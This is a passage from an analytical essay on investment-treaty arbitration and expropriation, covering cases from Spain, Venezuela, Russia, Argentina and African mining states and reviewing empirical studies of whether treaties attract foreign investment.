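Tribunals also treated the measures differently. In 2016 one rejected a claim over Spain's 2010 cuts because the investors had kept most of what they expected. In 2017 another awarded Eiser, an investment fund, €128 million for the later changes because it found they had replaced the whole system without regard for existing plants. A committee annulled that award in 2020 because an arbitrator had not disclosed ties to the firm of Eiser's damages expert. That year a third tribunal held that Spain had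 promised only a reasonable return, and awarded a group of solar investors €91 million because some plants had received less. Several tribunals declined to judge Spain's new 7 percent tax on electricity production under the fairness standard because the treaty exempted taxes.

The 2010 limits look like a tolerable response to a budget problem. The 2013 change is closer to a hold-up, because Spain used the plants' past profits to justify lower future payments. Even so, the "reasonable return" left most owners with considerably more than the minimum Spain could have forced on them.

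### Does protection deter good regulation?

Uruguay won its case against Philip Morris after six years. It spent about $10.3 million on its defence and recovered $7 million, so even a complete victory cost it more than $3 million. A charity funded by the American billionaire Michael Bloomberg helped it pay. Critics argue that a poor country without such help might give up a sensible rule as soon as a company threatened to sue, an effect they call regulatory chill.

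New Zealand is the clearest example of delay. In 2013 its government announced plain packaging for cigarettes but said it might wait for the outcome of legal challenges to Australia's similar law, including a treaty claim by Philip Morris. Parliament passed the law in 2016, after Australia had won the treaty case. But Britain and Ireland adopted plain packaging in 2015 without waiting. In Germany, the Swedish energy company Vattenfall claimed €1.4 billion over the environmental conditions for a coal power station in Hamburg, and a settlement gave it a less restrictive water permit. After a treaty claim by the American company Ethyl, Canada dropped restrictions on a petrol additive in 1998 and paid the company $13 million. Canada had also just lost a case about the restrictions under its internal trade rules, so the treaty claim may not have been decisive.

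Broader studies have reached conflicting conclusions. Gus Van Harten and Dayna Scott interviewed officials in the Canadian province of Ontario and found that ministries had begun to check proposals for trade and investment risks. Christine Côté studied Canadian health, safety and environmental regulation and found no clear sign that the threat of claims had held it back. Officials leave little evidence when they drop a rule before anyone proposes it, so researchers can easily miss the effect. Researchers can also mistake ordinary legal caution for fear of arbitration.

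Defenders of broad protection reply that a treaty allows a state to regulate but may require it to compensate investors. The British jurist Rosalyn Higgins described the question as whether society or the owner should bear the cost of a public benefit. *Investment Disputes and Abnormal Volatility of Stocks* (Baruník, Drábek and Nevrla, 2020) summarizes an economic argument that a state will regulate too much if the cost falls on foreign investors and it ignores their losses. Suppose a rule benefits the public by 50 and costs a foreign company 80. A government that considers only its own citizens' interests will adopt the rule unless it has to compensate the company.

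This reply is convincing where tribunals separate good rules from disguised takings cheaply and reliably, but often they do not. Exempting all regulation from expropriation claims would remove the risk for governments, but a NAFTA tribunal warned in 2000 that it would leave a "gaping loophole", since a state can take property through regulation. Making investors who bring weak claims pay the state's full legal costs would deter governments less from making good rules, without weakening protection against hold-up. Tribunals have not done this consistently. Philip Morris had to pay only about two-thirds of Uruguay's legal costs, and in Metalclad's case each side paid its own.

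## Seizures since 2000 and the struggle to collect awards

Governments began seizing property openly again even as they were finding quieter ways to take it. Hajzler (2010), in *Expropriation of Foreign Direct Investments*, extended the counts by Kobrin and Minor to 2006 and found that takings in developing countries had been rising since the mid-1990s. They were still far rarer than in the 1970s. If Kennedy's count to 1985 and Esberg and Perlman's to 2006 are comparable, governments carried out perhaps a few dozen acts of expropriation between 1985 and 2006, compared with 83 in 1975 alone.

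Mining and oil companies were again the most exposed, and seizures rose and fell with mineral prices. Natural resources made up a larger share of foreign investment in countries that seized property than in other countries, but not a larger share of output. Hajzler calls this puzzling, because investors have long regarded such projects as risky. One possible explanation is that a government with a poor reputation has to offer mining companies especially good terms, which then look especially bad for the country during a boom.

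These data stop just before Venezuela's largest oil seizures. For later years, the number of new claims gives a rough idea of how common seizures were. In *What resource nationalism means for Africa's miners*, Lünsche (2026) reports that the law firm DLA Piper counted 32 natural resource disputes filed with ICSID in the first ten months of 2025, already the highest annual total in a decade. Lünsche connects the trend to high metal prices, with gold at around $5,000 an ounce. But many claims concern taxes or permits, and an investor may file one years after the event.

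### Venezuela's oil opening and its reversal

The Orinoco Belt in eastern Venezuela contains one of the world's largest oil deposits, but the oil is so heavy that it barely flows. Companies have to treat it in expensive plants called upgraders before most refineries can use it. Venezuela nationalized its oil industry in 1976, but the government invited foreign companies back in the 1990s because oil was cheap and the state company, PDVSA, was short of capital.

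The Orinoco projects received generous terms. They paid 34 percent in income tax and, for up to nine years, a royalty of only 1 percent, while producers of ordinary oil paid an income tax of 67.7 percent and a royalty of 16.67 percent. ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil, Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil joined PDVSA in four projects and together spent well over $10 billion. If a later government changed the terms, the contracts required PDVSA to compensate its partners and allowed them to take it to arbitration abroad, but a clause capped the compensation when oil prices were high.

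The last upgrader opened in 2004. That October, President Hugo Chávez raised the royalty from 1 percent to 16.67 percent, and in 2006 a new extraction tax brought the total to a third. On a $50 barrel, these charges rose from 50 cents to almost $17. The government also raised the income tax to 50 percent. In February 2007 Chávez decreed that PDVSA must own at least 60 percent of each project, and on 1 May the state took over operations.

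Chevron, BP, Total and Statoil accepted the new terms by the June deadline. ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil refused, and Venezuela took everything they had in the projects. ConocoPhillips wrote off $4.5 billion. Chevron and BP kept their stakes because the shares taken from ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil gave PDVSA its majority in the projects where Chevron and BP were partners. Total and Statoil had to give up part of their stakes.

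This is close to a textbook case of the obsolescing bargain. The companies had sunk their money and proved that the upgraders worked, and the oil price had risen from about $12 a barrel in 1998 to more than $60. The case lacks only Vernon's learning mechanism, since the state was probably less able to run the projects alone than when it signed the contracts. Chávez had dismissed about 18,000 PDVSA employees after a strike in 2002–03. The state dealt with this by keeping four of the six foreign partners.

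Venezuela quickly paid two of the companies that stayed, with Total receiving $834 million and Statoil $266 million for the shares they gave up. Chevron remained a minority partner even as PDVSA went years without paying what it owed, and in 2022 the US government allowed Chevron to export Venezuelan oil to recover the debt.

### What ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips won

ExxonMobil was the first to pursue PDVSA's money abroad. In January 2008 it persuaded a London judge to freeze up to $12 billion of PDVSA's assets worldwide. Another judge lifted the order two months later, but about $300 million stayed frozen in New York. At the end of 2011 a tribunal awarded ExxonMobil $908 million under its contract. PDVSA settled the award within months, partly out of the frozen money and partly by deducting debts that it said ExxonMobil owed.

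ExxonMobil had also brought a treaty claim against the Venezuelan state. In 2014 an ICSID tribunal awarded it $1.6 billion, most of it for the Orinoco project. Three years later an annulment committee struck out that part because the tribunal had not properly dealt with the contract's cap on compensation. ExxonMobil brought the claim again, and in 2023 a new tribunal awarded it only about $77 million beyond what it had already received.

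ConocoPhillips did much better on paper. In 2019 an ICSID tribunal awarded it about $8.7 billion, because the tribunal did not apply the contractual cap to a treaty claim. An annulment committee upheld the award in January 2025. The two companies had lost similar projects in the same week, so an investor could hardly have predicted how much compensation the treaty would bring.

The only large sum that ConocoPhillips has collected came from a separate contract award of about $2 billion against PDVSA in April 2018. In May, ConocoPhillips used court orders to seize oil and terminals on the Dutch Caribbean islands where PDVSA stored and refined much of its export oil. The seizures disrupted PDVSA's exports, and by August it had agreed to pay in instalments. It paid roughly $750 million before stopping in 2019, the year the United States imposed sanctions on its oil trade. The seizures worked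 because PDVSA needed the terminals, and the payments ended when it had little export income left to protect.

### The fight over Citgo

PDVSA's most valuable property abroad is Citgo, an American company with three large refineries. Crystallex, a small Canadian mining company, found a way to reach it. Venezuela had cancelled Crystallex's contract for the Las Cristinas gold deposit in 2011, and in 2016 a tribunal awarded the company $1.2 billion plus interest.

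Crystallex's award was against the Venezuelan state, while Citgo belonged to PDVSA. A state company normally does not owe the state's debts, but in 2018 a federal judge in Delaware, Leonard Stark, ruled that Venezuela controlled PDVSA so completely that the two were legally the same. Crystallex could therefore claim the shares in Citgo's parent company. Venezuela paid Crystallex roughly $500 million before stopping payments.

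Other creditors joined, and Stark organized a single auction for all of them. Their claims totaled roughly $20 billion, and the court ranked them for payment, so the lowest-ranked creditors could recover nothing even if the highest-ranked were paid in full. In November 2025 Stark approved a sale to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the American hedge fund Elliott, for about $5.9 billion, which would cover less than a third of the claims.

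The sale hurt people who had no part in the seizures. The United States recognized the Venezuelan opposition as the country's government from 2019, so Chávez's opponents controlled Citgo and had to defend it against debts he had incurred.

In January 2026, American forces captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, and took him to New York. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, then led the government. Blum (2026), in *Paul Singer’s Elliott positioned to win Venezuela’s forced sale of Citgo Petroleum*, expected Amber to complete its purchase that month or soon after, but the sale had not closed by the start of December.

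Venezuela appealed, arguing that the sale process appeared biased. At a hearing in October, the appeal judges seemed unconvinced, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Questions Claims Of Bias In $6B Citgo Sale*. The same month, another appeal court rejected Venezuela's attempt to use its own law to void nearly $3 billion in defaulted bonds, according to Law360's *2nd Circuit Rejects Venezuela's Bid To Void $3B In Bonds*. PDVSA had pledged half of Citgo as security for those bonds, so no buyer can own the company free of the bondholders' claim until they are satisfied.

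The creditors are also fighting each other. Gold Reserve, a mining company that lost another Venezuelan gold project, bid unsuccessfully for Citgo and then sued Rusoro, a fellow creditor, over the failed bid (Law360, *Rusoro Says Gold Reserve Can't Blame It For Failed Citgo Bid*). On 30 November 2026, Gold Reserve asked the Delaware court to reopen the auction. La República's *Gold Reserve solicita a tribunal estadounidense reabrir subasta de Citgo* (2026) attributes the request to a sharp rise in Citgo's value caused by strong refining margins. *Miner Asks US Court to Reopen Citgo Auction* (Mann, 2026) reports that Gold Reserve cites a bid of $12.13 billion. If the figures are comparable, the higher bid would cover about 60 percent of the claims. A higher price could help Gold Reserve, which is near the back of the queue, but creditors near the front would gain nothing from it and would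 lose from further delay.

Even after a final court ruling, the US Treasury can use sanctions to block the seizure of Citgo. Farnetano (2026), in *OFAC frena embargo de Citgo hasta el 18 de diciembre de 2026*, reports that the Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, has blocked any seizure until 18 December 2026. In September OFAC issued *General License No. 52C*, which lets American companies do business with PDVSA again. Their contracts must require disputes to be resolved in the United States, Britain, France or Singapore, and most payments to PDVSA must go into funds that the US government designates. The license does not permit anyone to enforce a judgment or an award against PDVSA's property.

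The US government is therefore protecting new investors while earlier ones wait. This resembles the diplomatic protection of the 1930s, when an investor's claim competed with the home state's other interests. ConocoPhillips has a valid award and a US court is selling the debtor's property, but the company's own government can still stop the sale to help Venezuela's oil industry recover. The number of claimants also keeps growing. In June 2026 an appeal court in Washington upheld an award of more than $100 million to a Barbadian oil investor, according to Law360's *Split DC Circ. Backs Venezuela's $108M Arbitration Order*.

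### Yukos: $50 billion on paper

The largest investment award in history concerns Yukos, once Russia's biggest oil company. Police arrested its head, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, in October 2003, after he had begun to finance opposition parties. The tax authorities then demanded more than $20 billion in back taxes and fines. In December 2004 the state auctioned Yukos's main production company to an unknown bidder, and the state oil company Rosneft bought the bidder days later. Yukos went bankrupt in 2006.

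The main shareholders were companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man that belonged to Khodorkovsky's Russian partners. They sued under the Energy Charter Treaty, which Russia had signed but never ratified. In 2014 a tribunal in The Hague found that Russia had used the tax demands to bankrupt Yukos and pass its assets to state companies. It awarded the shareholders about $50 billion, after reducing the damages by a quarter because Yukos had abused tax breaks.

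Russia challenged the award in the Dutch courts. A court set it aside in 2016, another restored it in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, twenty years after the claim began. With interest, Russia then owed more than $65 billion, and the shareholders had collected almost nothing. They had tried to seize Russian property in several countries, including vodka trademarks, but most of what a state owns abroad is immune from seizure or hard to find.

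A former Yukos subsidiary did collect on a smaller claim. It held awards against the Yukos production company that Rosneft had bought, and Rosneft paid about $425 million in 2010 after Dutch and English courts had supported the claim. Rosneft sold its oil and borrowed money in the West, so an unpaid debt could disrupt its business in a way it could not disrupt the Russian state.

### YPF: a promise written into a company's bylaws

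When Argentina privatized its oil company YPF in 1993, it tried to reassure investors with an unusual commitment. According to *Petersen Energía Inversora v. Argentine Republic* (2026), a ruling by the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, YPF's bylaws required the government to offer to buy all other shareholders' shares if it ever regained control of 49 percent of the shares. A formula set the price above the market, and shares acquired in breach of the rule would carry no votes. The prospectus repeated the promise, and the government raised more than $1.1 billion from sales on the New York Stock Exchange alone.

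In April 2012, President Cristina Fernández de Kirchner announced that the state would take 51 percent of YPF from its Spanish owner, Repsol. She accused Repsol of paying out profits instead of drilling. The accusation had some basis, since Repsol had agreed to pay out 90 percent of profits so that another shareholder, Petersen, could service the loans it had used to buy its stake. But years of price controls had also discouraged drilling. The deputy economy minister, Axel Kicillof, told the Senate that YPF's bylaws were a "bear trap" and that it would be "stupid" to obey them.

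Repsol sued in Argentina, Spain and New York. It also sued Chevron when that company agreed to develop YPF's shale fields. Argentina needed foreign partners for the shale, and few would come while Repsol threatened them with lawsuits. In 2014 Argentina gave Repsol $5 billion in bonds, about half of what it had demanded, and Repsol soon sold them for cash. Repsol obtained this settlement in two years, without waiting for an award, because it could obstruct investment that Argentina still wanted.

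Petersen, which owned about a quarter of YPF, got no offer. Without dividends it could not repay its lenders. They took its shares, and it went bankrupt. The litigation funder Burford Capital bought Petersen's claim for €15 million and agreed to give Petersen 30 percent of any judgment. Burford later bought a similar claim from the hedge fund Eton Park. In 2023 a New York judge, Loretta Preska, ordered Argentina to pay $16.1 billion, equal to about 45 percent of its 2024 budget. WilmerHale's *Second Circuit Vacates $16.1 Billion Judgment in Long‑Running Litigation Against Argentina* (2026) calls it the largest judgment ever against a state in a US court.

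On 27 March 2026 the appeal court reversed it by two votes to one. The majority agreed that the seizure had triggered the duty to make an offer. But the bylaws were subject to Argentine law, and the majority concluded that Argentina's civil codes and expropriation law did not allow shareholders to claim damages for the breach. The promise had looked strong because foreigners could sue over it in New York, but their remedy still depended on the host state's law.

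Burford is still pursuing the claim. Punto Biz's *Juicio YPF* (2026) reports that the claimants asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case on 30 September, the last possible day. The Rio Times' *YPF Oil Group Case Closed, US$16.1B Voided* (2026) reports that Preska formally voided her judgment and closed the case on 19 October. Argentina opposed the Supreme Court petition on 2 December. Perfil's *Argentina le pidió a la Corte de EE.UU. que no revise* (2026) adds that Burford began a parallel ICSID case in September for $14.4 billion, which could take five to ten years. So far the only certain gain for Petersen's creditors is the €15 million from Burford.

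### Russia since 2022: seizure as retaliation

After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, and Germany took control of the local subsidiaries of Gazprom and Rosneft. In April 2023 President Vladimir Putin signed a decree that let Russia place foreign companies' assets under "temporary management" in response to such measures. He immediately applied it to power stations owned by Finland's Fortum and Germany's Uniper. In July he added the Russian businesses of the food company Danone and the brewer Carlsberg.

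These seizures don't fit the obsolescing bargain well. Breweries and yoghurt factories had been unlikely targets in the 1970s, and Russia chose companies by their nationality rather than their profits. It also wanted something to trade for its own frozen property. But the seizures did reward well-connected Russians. The new manager of Danone's Russian business, for example, was a nephew of the Chechen leader Ramzan Kadyrov.

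Companies that wanted to leave also lost most of the value of their property without any seizure. From October 2024, a seller from an "unfriendly" country had to accept a discount of at least 60 percent, and the state charged a levy of 35 percent of the market value. A seller that bore the levy kept at most 5 percent of the market value.

Carlsberg recovered about $320 million in December 2024 by selling its brewery business to Russian managers in a deal that also settled its lawsuits. Danone also sold at a low price. Putin returned a heater factory to the Italian company Ariston in March 2025, less than a year after seizing it. All three companies reached these outcomes through political negotiation, without waiting for a tribunal. Fortum started arbitration, but the Yukos shareholders' experience gives it little reason to expect early payment.

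The threat of losing future investment could hardly restrain Russia, because hundreds of Western companies were already leaving and sanctions barred much new business. Ceylon had been in much the same position after it lost its American aid. Western governments might still restrain Russia by threatening to confiscate its frozen reserves, but, as with the aid to Ceylon, they could carry out that threat only once.

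### Gold and uranium in Africa, 2023–2026

In Mali, a military government adopted a mining code in August 2023 that let the state and local investors own up to 35 percent of a mine. It then demanded back taxes from foreign companies. In November 2024 it detained the chief executive of the Australian company Resolute and two colleagues during a visit to the capital, Bamako. Resolute agreed to pay $160 million, half of it at once, and the three men went free.

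The Canadian company Barrick held out longer. Its Loulo-Gounkoto complex was one of the largest gold mines in Africa. Mali jailed four of its employees, blocked its exports and removed three tonnes of its gold by helicopter. Barrick stopped work in January 2025 and took the dispute to ICSID. In June a Malian court handed the mine to a temporary administrator, who restarted it on a small scale.

Barrick and Mali settled in November 2025. Mali released the employees and returned the mine, and Barrick dropped its ICSID case and accepted the new code. Reuters put Barrick's payment at 244 billion CFA francs, or about $430 million. Mali therefore obtained more money and a larger share without having to run the mine for long. But most of a year's production was lost while gold was reaching record prices, the kind of loss that a tax linked to the gold price would have avoided. Barrick's arbitration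 claim may have helped it get the mine back, though Mali's need for an experienced operator was probably more important.

The military government that took power in Niger in July 2023 was hostile to France, the former colonial power. In June 2025 it nationalized the Somaïr uranium mine, choosing to do without the mine's operator, the French state company Orano, which owned 63 percent. In September an ICSID tribunal ordered Niger not to sell the uranium that Orano claimed. In November Niger announced that it would sell the uranium on the open market, and trucks carried about 1,000 tonnes away from the mine. At the end of 2025 Orano had recovered neither the mine nor any money. France had little left that it could threaten to withdraw, because its soldiers had already gone and most of its aid had stopped.

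In 2024 Burkina Faso took over two gold mines that the London-listed company Endeavour had sold to a local buyer, which had not paid in full. To settle the dispute, the state promised Endeavour $60 million and a 3 percent royalty on part of the future output, far less than the original price of more than $300 million. Endeavour had reason to accept because it still had other mines in the country.

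Cameroon's dispute with the Australian company Sundance over the Mbalam-Nabeba iron ore deposit has not yet moved beyond the award. In July 2026 Sundance announced that a tribunal had ordered Cameroon to pay it about $616 million, according to Mining Weekly's *Sundance Resources says it has won $616m Cameroon arbitration over iron-ore project* (2026). Sundance never built the mine, so Cameroon had no working business to gain, and Sundance had no continuing operation it could use to put pressure on Cameroon.

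### Who got paid

Lupaka, a small Canadian mining company, fared better than most of the large ones. In 2018 villagers in Peru blocked the road to its gold project. The police did not end the blockade, and Lupaka lost the project to a lender. A tribunal held Peru responsible in 2025. *Lupaka Gold lands $49M from Peru to settle dispute* (Jamasmie, 2026) reports that Peru had paid most of the award by August 2026.

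Tanzania cancelled a nickel licence held by the Australian company Indiana Resources in 2018. A tribunal awarded Indiana $109 million in 2023. Tanzania sought to annul the award, but while that request was pending the two sides settled for $90 million, which Tanzania had paid in full by early 2025. Under a new president, the country was trying to attract mining companies again.

Argentina paid Repsol but still owes money for the airline Aerolíneas Argentinas, which it took from Spanish owners in 2008. An ICSID tribunal ruled against Argentina in 2017, and the debt has grown to $390 million. According to Perfil, American courts in 2026 allowed the current holder of the claim, Titan Consortium, to pursue Argentine assets, and Argentina turned to the Supreme Court in December. Titan owns nothing that Argentina needs and, unlike Repsol, cannot discourage Argentina's partners.

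| Investor and host state | Taken or blocked | Award or settlement | Recovered | Main pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repsol, Argentina | 2012 | $5 billion (2014) | all, in bonds | lawsuits against new partners |
| Indiana, Tanzania | 2018 | $109 million, settled for $90 million | $90 million | wish for new investment |
| Lupaka, Peru | 2018 | award of 2025 | $49 million | wish for credit and investment |
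| ExxonMobil, Venezuela (contract claim) | 2007 | $908 million (2011) | settled, after deductions | frozen bank accounts |
| ConocoPhillips, Venezuela | 2007 | about $2 billion (2018) and $8.7 billion (2019) | roughly $750 million | seized oil terminals |
| Crystallex, Venezuela | 2011 | $1.2 billion (2016) | roughly $500 million | claim on Citgo |
| Titan, Argentina | 2008 | $390 million with interest | nothing reported | court orders against assets |
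| Yukos shareholders, Russia | 2004 | $50 billion (2014) | almost nothing | pursuit of property abroad |

The pressures listed for Peru and Tanzania are inferences, since neither government explained why it paid. The size of an award also matters. Lupaka's $49 million is a small item in Peru's budget, while $65 billion would be a serious loss even for Russia. But the largest awards also went against states that had already broken with the investors' home countries, and there are too few cases to tell whether size or isolation did more to prevent payment. Rosneft's payment in 2010 and PDVSA's in 2018 suggest that even a hostile state will let its companies pay when a creditor can interrupt a trade they depend on.

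## Did treaties make the promises credible?

If investment treaties had made host states' promises credible, companies would have invested more in the states that signed them, those states would have seized less property from the companies covered, and companies whose property was still seized would have recovered its value. Any of these effects can occur without the others. For example, a company may learn of a treaty only when its lawyers look for a way to sue. It may then get compensation under the treaty, but the treaty played no part in its decision to invest.

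Researchers usually test whether treaties attract investment by comparing how much companies from one country invest in another before and after the two governments ratify a treaty. To test whether treaties deter seizures, they would need to compare companies with and without treaty protection in the same state and industry. They can study compensation by following claims from filing to payment, though many settlements are secret.

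The evidence is not experimental, because governments choose when and with whom to sign treaties. A home state is most likely to want a treaty where its companies already have a lot to protect, and a host state often signs while it is also selling state companies and lifting capital controls. In both cases, investment would be high after the treaty even if the treaty had no effect. Comparisons can also understate a treaty's effect, because a state that investors distrust has the most reason to sign, and the treaty may keep investment there from falling without making it rise. Multinational companies also make the effect harder to measure by investing through subsidiaries in countries that have a treaty with the host, so some money from countries without one is protected too.

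### The search for an effect on investment

*Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?* (Hallward-Driemeier 2003), one of the first careful studies of the question, followed investment from 20 rich countries in 31 developing ones between 1980 and 2000. Within each pair of countries, investment did not rise significantly after a treaty was ratified, and there was no clear change from five years before to five years after. The share of investment covered by a treaty rose from less than 5 percent to about half over the period, but nearly all of that increase came from more pairs of countries signing treaties.

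Existing investment may also lead governments to sign treaties. To allow for this, Hallward-Driemeier predicted each treaty from the number of treaties the host state had with other countries. This assumes that India's treaties with Britain and France, for example, indicate how willing India is to sign one with the United States but do not otherwise matter to American investors. After this correction, the estimated effect of a treaty on the amount of investment became negative, which suggests that investment had been leading to treaties. The assumption is open to doubt, because a government that signs many treaties is probably changing other policies too, and an American company can use India's treaty with France by investing through a French subsidiary.

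Other researchers found large effects. Neumayer and Spess estimated in 2005 that a developing country that signed many treaties could nearly double its share of the world's foreign investment. Salacuse and Sullivan calculated that a treaty with the United States brought in an extra $1 billion a year. Yackee (2006), in *Sacrificing Sovereignty*, repeated Neumayer and Spess's analysis and found that their result largely disappeared after fairly minor changes to the statistical model.

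Critics could fairly object that the sceptical studies counted treaties no investor could enforce. West Germany had signed treaties with more than 50 developing countries by 1984, but none of those in force gave investors effective access to arbitration. For *Bilateral Investment Treaties, Credible Commitment, and the Rule of (International) Law* (2008), Yackee therefore read nearly 1,000 treaties and classed a treaty as strong only if it let investors start binding arbitration over a wide range of disputes without further consent from the host state. If arbitration makes a promise credible, the strong treaties should have attracted the most investment.

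Treaties did not consistently make the promises credible. In the most favourable of Yackee's four basic estimates, a country that went from having no strong treaties to having one with every major capital exporter received only 9 percent more investment. Weak treaties appeared to have a larger effect, which makes little sense if arbitration is what reassures investors. Once Yackee controlled for privatization, capital controls and political risk insurance, strong treaties had no significant effect. Countries where the World Bank's insurer had issued new cover did receive more investment, but this is weak evidence that insurance attracts investment, because companies usually arrange it late, when they have nearly decided to invest.

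Yackee suggested that executives knew little about the treaties. In a 1976 survey, only 16 percent of executives were familiar with ICSID. Large investors could also write arbitration into their own contracts, and the treaties' wording was too vague for a company to predict what a tribunal would decide.

Two later studies reached the opposite conclusion. *Do Bilateral Investment Treaties Attract Foreign Direct Investment?* (Frenkel and Walter, 2017) scored 1,676 treaties on details such as which disputes an investor could bring and how many forums it could choose from, and found that stronger provisions went with more investment. *The impact of heterogeneity in bilateral investment treaties on foreign direct investment* (Zhu, Kim and Hwang, 2025) reported a similar result for 2009 to 2021. These scores contain much more information than Yackee's two categories. But strong treaties are mostly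 recent, and the governments that accepted them may have been opening their economies in other ways at the same time.

### What 2,107 estimates add up to

*Does Investor Protection Increase Foreign Direct Investment?* (Brada, Drabek and Iwasaki, 2020) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of this research. It covers 2,107 estimates from 74 studies, with data from 1970 to 2017. About three-fifths of the estimates concern bilateral investment treaties, and the rest concern wider investment or trade agreements.

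The studies measured investment in different ways, so Brada and colleagues converted every estimate into a partial correlation:

r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df is roughly the number of observations. The partial correlation lies between −1 and 1 and measures how closely treaties and investment move together after controlling for other influences. A t of 2 is just enough for most researchers to call a result statistically significant, but with 2,000 observations it gives a partial correlation of only 0.045.

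| Way of combining the estimates | All agreements | Bilateral investment treaties |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | 0.039 | 0.047 |
| Average that allows for real differences between studies | 0.032 | 0.039 |
| Only estimates with enough data to detect an effect this small | 0.017 | 0.014 |
| After correction for publication bias | 0.018 to 0.021 | 0.016 to 0.017 |

All the averages in the table are below 0.07, a range that economists who do meta-analyses call very small. A quarter of published results in economics fall in that range. The estimated effect tends to be smaller with better data and better correction.

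Publication bias arises when journals prefer results that confirm what people expect. If treaties had no effect and journals published everything, positive and negative estimates should be about equally common, but 1,569 were positive and 538 negative. A small real effect would explain some of this imbalance, so Brada and colleagues also counted the estimates above and below 0.017, their estimate of the effect from the studies with enough data. They still found more above (1,223) than below (884).

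Brada and colleagues concluded that the effect of treaties on investment was small enough to treat as zero, but warned that existing methods might be too weak to find a real one. Only 210 of the 2,107 estimates had an adequate chance of detecting an effect of that size, and the typical estimate's chance was about 16 percent. The studies that followed best practices found a somewhat larger effect, still small but big enough to matter. In an earlier draft, which used 1,099 estimates from 41 studies, Brada and colleagues had concluded that treaties modestly increased investment.

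A correlation can also be tiny even when the effect is large enough to matter to a finance minister. Suppose that treaties raise investment by 10 percent, that half of all pairs of countries have one, and that investment varies so much for other reasons that a typical pair is off by a factor of seven from its expected level. The correlation would then be only about 0.025. An earlier meta-analysis by Christian Bellak, which Brada and colleagues summarize, is easier to interpret because it measured the effect in percent. The average effect in the studies was between 4 and 13 percent, depending on the measure of investment. After a correction for publication bias, the effect on yearly investment fell to 2.3 percent.

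Results depended more on which home countries a study included than on most of the technical choices researchers argue about. Studies of investors from rich countries found larger effects than studies that included treaties between two poor countries, which had little capital to export. An average over all treaties may therefore be a poor guide to the effect of a treaty between, for example, Germany and a country that wants investment from a German power company.

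### Where the obsolescing bargain is severe

Bauerle Danzman (2016), in *Contracting with Whom?*, reasoned that treaties should matter most in infrastructure, where the investment is immobile, contracts with the state are long and the customers vote. A clothing manufacturer, by contrast, has little need of a treaty because it can move its sewing machines and has no contract with the government. The study covered 114 developing countries from 1985 to 2011, using World Bank records of private investment in energy, telecommunications, transport and water.

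Each additional strong treaty, meaning one with effective arbitration, was associated with 12 to 31 percent more investment in infrastructure, though the increase shrank as a country signed more of them. Strong treaties had no significant association with total foreign investment. Treaties without effective arbitration had no significant association with either infrastructure investment or total foreign investment, which supports the idea that infrastructure investors value the right to sue.

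The pattern of disputes fits this. Of the cases filed at ICSID by the end of 2014, 62 percent concerned infrastructure, mining or oil, and 13 percent fell in the category that includes manufacturing. Two other studies are also consistent with it. Frenkel and Walter report that Colen and colleagues found that treaties had an effect in capital-intensive industries in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Bauerle Danzman reports that Kerner and Lawrence found that American companies invested more in buildings and machinery abroad when a treaty covered them.

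Privatization could still explain part of the infrastructure result. In the 1990s many governments, including Argentina's, signed treaties and sold their utilities within a few years of each other, and foreign investors could not buy utilities that were not for sale. Bauerle Danzman tested for this kind of problem by predicting each country's treaties from those of its neighbours, and found no sign of it. But the neighbours were often selling their utilities in the same years, so the test may not rule out privatization. The data also exclude mines and oilfields, the businesses Vernon had in mind.

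Even so, this is the best evidence that treaties make promises more believable, because the effect appears where the theory predicts it. That pattern would also explain why the average effect across all investment is so small. But the benefit for host states is limited, since power stations and water networks create fewer jobs than factories, although better infrastructure may attract factories later.

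### Evidence from cancelled and rewritten treaties

Ending a treaty can be a better test of its effect on investment than signing one, because the government is less likely to be opening the economy at the same time. India began cancelling most of its treaties in 2016. In *The effects of India's bilateral investment treaties termination on foreign direct investment*, Kotyrlo and Kalachyhin (2023) compared investment with an estimate of what it would have been without the cancellations, and found that it had fallen significantly. But some of the fall may be due to tax changes, because India also tightened its tax treaties with Mauritius and Singapore in 2016, and much of the foreign money entering India came through those two countries.

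Public Citizen, an American campaign group that opposes investor–state arbitration, looked at India and four other countries that had cancelled treaties. It reports that investment from the former treaty partner rose after more than half of the cancellations, which shows that investors did not flee. But investment in a growing economy usually rises anyway, so comparing investment before and after a cancellation cannot show that the treaty had been useless.

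China, by contrast, has rewritten old treaties to give investors stronger rights. Yang, Bellak and Leibrecht (2025), in *Bilateral Investment Treaties with Strong Investors’ Rights Protection*, studied China's new treaty with Uzbekistan. They used a weighted average of other countries to estimate how much China would have invested in Uzbekistan under the old treaty. After ratification, actual investment was significantly higher than this estimate, and the increase came before Uzbekistan adopted other policies to attract investors. *The Limits of Diplomacy by Treaty* (2024) also links China's treaties to more investment between partners.

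Many large Chinese investors are state-owned, however, and may invest where their government has recently improved relations, whatever the treaty says about arbitration. Kim and Steinbach studied treaty reforms around the world and found that revised and newly enforced agreements had no effect on investment flows. The recent studies suggest that treaties sometimes attract investment, but they do not support the doubling that Neumayer and Spess reported.

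### Did states seize less?

Seizures became more common again from the mid-1990s, just as the number of treaties was growing fastest. This does not prove the treaties failed, because there was far more foreign property to seize by then, and commodity prices were high after 2000.

Few studies have compared companies with and without treaty protection in the same industry, and dispute records would distort the comparison. A protected company files a claim that researchers can count, while an unprotected one may accept a bad offer and leave. A simple count of known disputes would therefore make treaties appear to cause seizures.

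Bolivia offers a rough test. On 1 May 2006 President Evo Morales sent soldiers to the gas fields and gave foreign companies 180 days to sign new contracts that left the state in control. The companies included Spain's Repsol and France's Total, whose home countries had treaties in force with Bolivia. All the companies signed. The right to arbitration did not stop Bolivia from making the demand, and the companies accepted worse terms rather than bring a claim over fields they wanted to keep. In 2007 Venezuela also took oil projects from two companies that had treaty protection.

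Bauerle Danzman cites surveys, whose respondents included political risk insurers and the chief lawyers of large American firms, which found that many companies either did not know about the treaties or gave them little attention. If treaties greatly reduced the danger of seizure, insurers should care about them, because their own money is at stake. Some government insurers do prefer to cover projects in countries with a treaty.

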